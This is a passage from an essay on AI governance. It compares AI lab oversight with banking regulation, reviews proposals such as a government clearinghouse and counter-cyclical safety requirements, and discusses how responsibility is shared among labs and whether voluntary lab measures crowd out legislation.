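Whether this is a good reason to keep safeguards diverse depends on how bad a single failure would be. A country can usually survive the loss of one bank, so regulators worry most about many failing together. But in the example, diversification also cuts the chance that at least one bank fails, from 27.1 to 2.8 percent. If one lab's failure could be a catastrophe, that chance matters more than the chance of many failing together, and labs should copy a safeguard that works. For the same reason, Crockett's view that regulators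 shouldn't try to prevent every individual failure applies poorly to AI.

Mehta argues that most current AI governance resembles the supervision of individual banks, because capability tests and scaling policies deal with one model or one lab at a time. Mehta proposes that labs report dangerous findings about their internal models to a government clearinghouse, which could notice if the same jailbreak worked at two labs or if several labs crossed a danger threshold at about the same time. Labs would also have to meet safety requirements proportionate to the risk, such as more outside testing or tighter limits on a model's access to tools.

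One input measures how much damage a misaligned model could do. It multiplies the computing power used in training by two scores between 0 and 1, one for how independently the model acts and one for how many other systems and users it can affect. A model trained with 100 units of computing power that scores 0.8 for independence and 0.5 for reach would rate 40. The same model would rate close to zero if it were almost completely sealed off, even though someone could connect it to other systems in an afternoon. Mehta therefore sets a minimum reach score for very capable models.

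Mehta also borrows the counter-cyclical buffer, a rule that makes banks build up extra capital during a lending boom. Safety requirements would tighten when capabilities across the industry were rising quickly and relax when progress slowed. Anthropic's current commitments can do the opposite. Its firmest duty to delay lapses when a competitor closes in, even a careless one, which is most likely when the race is fast. Such a rule is understandable for a company acting alone, but a regulator that could bind every lab would want requirements to tighten as the race sped up.

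The comparison with banking has limits, several of which Mehta acknowledges. Auditors can check a bank's capital against its accounts, but labs have no equivalent accounts for safety. Markets do not continuously reprice a lab's risk, and AI capabilities can change within weeks. A central bank can lend to banks in a panic, but nobody has a similar way to contain a misaligned system that has already spread. Nobody has tried the proposed measures, and labs would have reasons to game them, as banks gamed their own risk estimates. A government could also misuse the clearinghouse to pressure labs it disliked, which is a serious worry after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

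*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses mathematical models to study AI agents in finance. In these models, monitoring cannot remove the danger of many firms relying on the same AI model, so regulators have to limit that reliance beforehand. Firms also spend too little on prevention because much of the benefit goes to others, and the shortfall is larger for firms whose failure would spread further. The claim about monitoring assumes that the systemic event is irreversible. Monitoring could still help with failures that build up slowly enough for someone to intervene.

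### Who is responsible when many labs contribute

If several labs contribute to a danger, each can blame the others. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2014) calls a similar difficulty inside governments the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to say who is responsible for it. Recasting the risk as an action helps with this inside a lab, because it gives a task to a particular office, but it helps less between labs.

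The five-lab calculation shows a small version of the problem. Each lab can lower the total risk by about 6.6 percentage points if it alone becomes safe. Those five reductions add up to about 33 points, but the total risk is 41 percent. The other 8 points come from cases in which two or more labs would each have caused a disaster. In those cases, every lab involved can truthfully say that a disaster would have happened even if it had been safe.

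A better way to assign responsibility is to ask what each lab contributed, whether it knew the danger, and whether it could have acted differently. By that test, a lab that supplies a harmful service is responsible for its own part even if a competitor would have taken the customer. The 4-point fall in the refusal calculation measures how much good refusing would do, but it doesn't excuse the lab for supplying the service. Blaming whoever is in charge doesn't work because nobody is in charge of all the labs, and blaming the industry as a whole gives no particular lab anything to do.

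A survey found that experts assign labs a great deal of responsibility. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's reasons. They recruited 272 AI experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 risks. For most questions, the experts rated only risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each one.

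The experts rated the responsibility of seven kinds of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Developers of general-purpose AI, the category that includes the labs, received a median rating of 4 or 5 on nearly all 24 risks. The experts agreed especially often on the safety of AI systems and on malicious use. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also received 4 or 5 on most risks. Members of the public affected by AI usually received 2 or 3, although the experts considered them and AI users the most vulnerable.

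The experts also estimated the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They made one estimate assuming business as usual and another assuming that companies and governments make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

| Risk | Business as usual | With practical efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
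| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Competitive dynamics, the most plainly structural of the three, showed the largest proportional fall. The experts may have thought racing was comparatively easy to reduce, but the study did not specify the efforts, so different experts may have imagined different policies. The estimates are also uncertain. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it, 79 percent of the experts came from Europe or North America, and subject experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

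Saeri and colleagues warn that responsibility shared among many actors can become an "accountability sink", where nobody is accountable. They want developers and governments to keep the main responsibility, with others adding protection. But competition puts a developer that takes precautions at a disadvantage and gives it a reason to lobby for weaker rules, so developers and governments, the two groups the experts relied on most, could fail together. Saeri and colleagues also argue that risks from market structure need competition policy or labour protections, because safeguards built into models cannot resolve them.

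The responsibility scores combine whether an actor should act, whether it has the skills and resources to act, and how far it causes the harm. A lab might score highly on competitive dynamics because it is racing, even if it could do little about the race alone. The study therefore supports holding labs responsible, but it doesn't indicate which risks a lab could reduce alone, and it didn't examine which safeguards work.

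### Whether a lab's own measures discourage laws

An action that a lab owns could even raise the total risk if it persuades people that laws are unnecessary. Chater and Loewenstein (2023) make this argument about public policy in *The i-frame and the s-frame*. As behavioural scientists, they had spent years designing ways to help individuals save more or use less energy. They now think this work drew attention away from systemic changes such as taxes and regulation. They call the focus on individuals the i-frame and the focus on rules and institutions the s-frame.

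They argue, in part, that individual measures often achieve little. They cite an analysis of 126 trials by two American "nudge units", government teams that try to change behaviour without compulsion. The average effect was 1.4 percent, compared with 8.7 percent in studies published in academic journals. They also describe how companies promoted individual remedies while lobbying against regulation. Fossil fuel companies, for example, encouraged people to think about their personal carbon footprints.

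Experiments give some support to the idea of crowding out. In one by Loewenstein and two colleagues, 70 percent of participants supported a carbon tax when it was the only option. When a green-energy nudge was also available, only 55 percent supported the tax, either alone or with the nudge, according to TABLE, a platform for debates about food systems. A repeat of the survey found a smaller fall, from 72 to 63 percent. The effect disappeared when participants learned how little the nudge was likely to achieve.

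Critics doubt that this matters much in practice. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who worked in the White House, said he had never seen a nudge crowd out a larger reform. Chater and Loewenstein replied in *Where next for behavioral public policy?* (2023) that other senior officials had told them of such cases. They accepted that individual and systemic measures can work together and that the danger comes from presenting one as a substitute for the other.

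Newer experiments support the critics. Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025), in *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, tested 303 people in Iran and two Australian groups of 308 and about 625. Participants rated different mixtures of individual and government climate measures, and some in the second Australian experiment saw only individual ones. Support for government policies stayed about the same whichever measures people saw. The carbon-tax experiments had offered the nudge as an alternative to the tax, so people may keep supporting a law when they hear about voluntary measures but support it less when someone offers those measures in its place.

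A lab is a company rather than a household, but Chater and Loewenstein allow the "players" in their scheme to be groups. A safeguard at one lab changes one player's behaviour, while a law changes the rules for all of them. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) provide more direct evidence about companies in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*. They told voters, environmental activists and government officials about companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less likely to seek strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. Their 2017 working paper had reported the effect only when nearly all companies joined.

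If the same is true of AI, one lab acting alone is unlikely to weaken support for a law much. A voluntary agreement among all five labs in the earlier calculation would lower the risk much further, but it could also convince legislators that a law was unnecessary. The labs could then abandon the agreement when it became expensive, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

So far, voluntary frameworks have not prevented AI laws. But these laws let the labs decide much of what the rules contain, and there is little independent checking in California and New York. Voluntary frameworks might therefore be crowding out stronger laws. It is hard to tell, because nobody knows what legislators would have passed if the labs had offered less.

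The carbon-tax experiments suggest that a lab can partly remedy this problem by explaining plainly how much risk its own measures leave in place. Anthropic's rules for risk reports that rely on marginal risk come close to requiring this.
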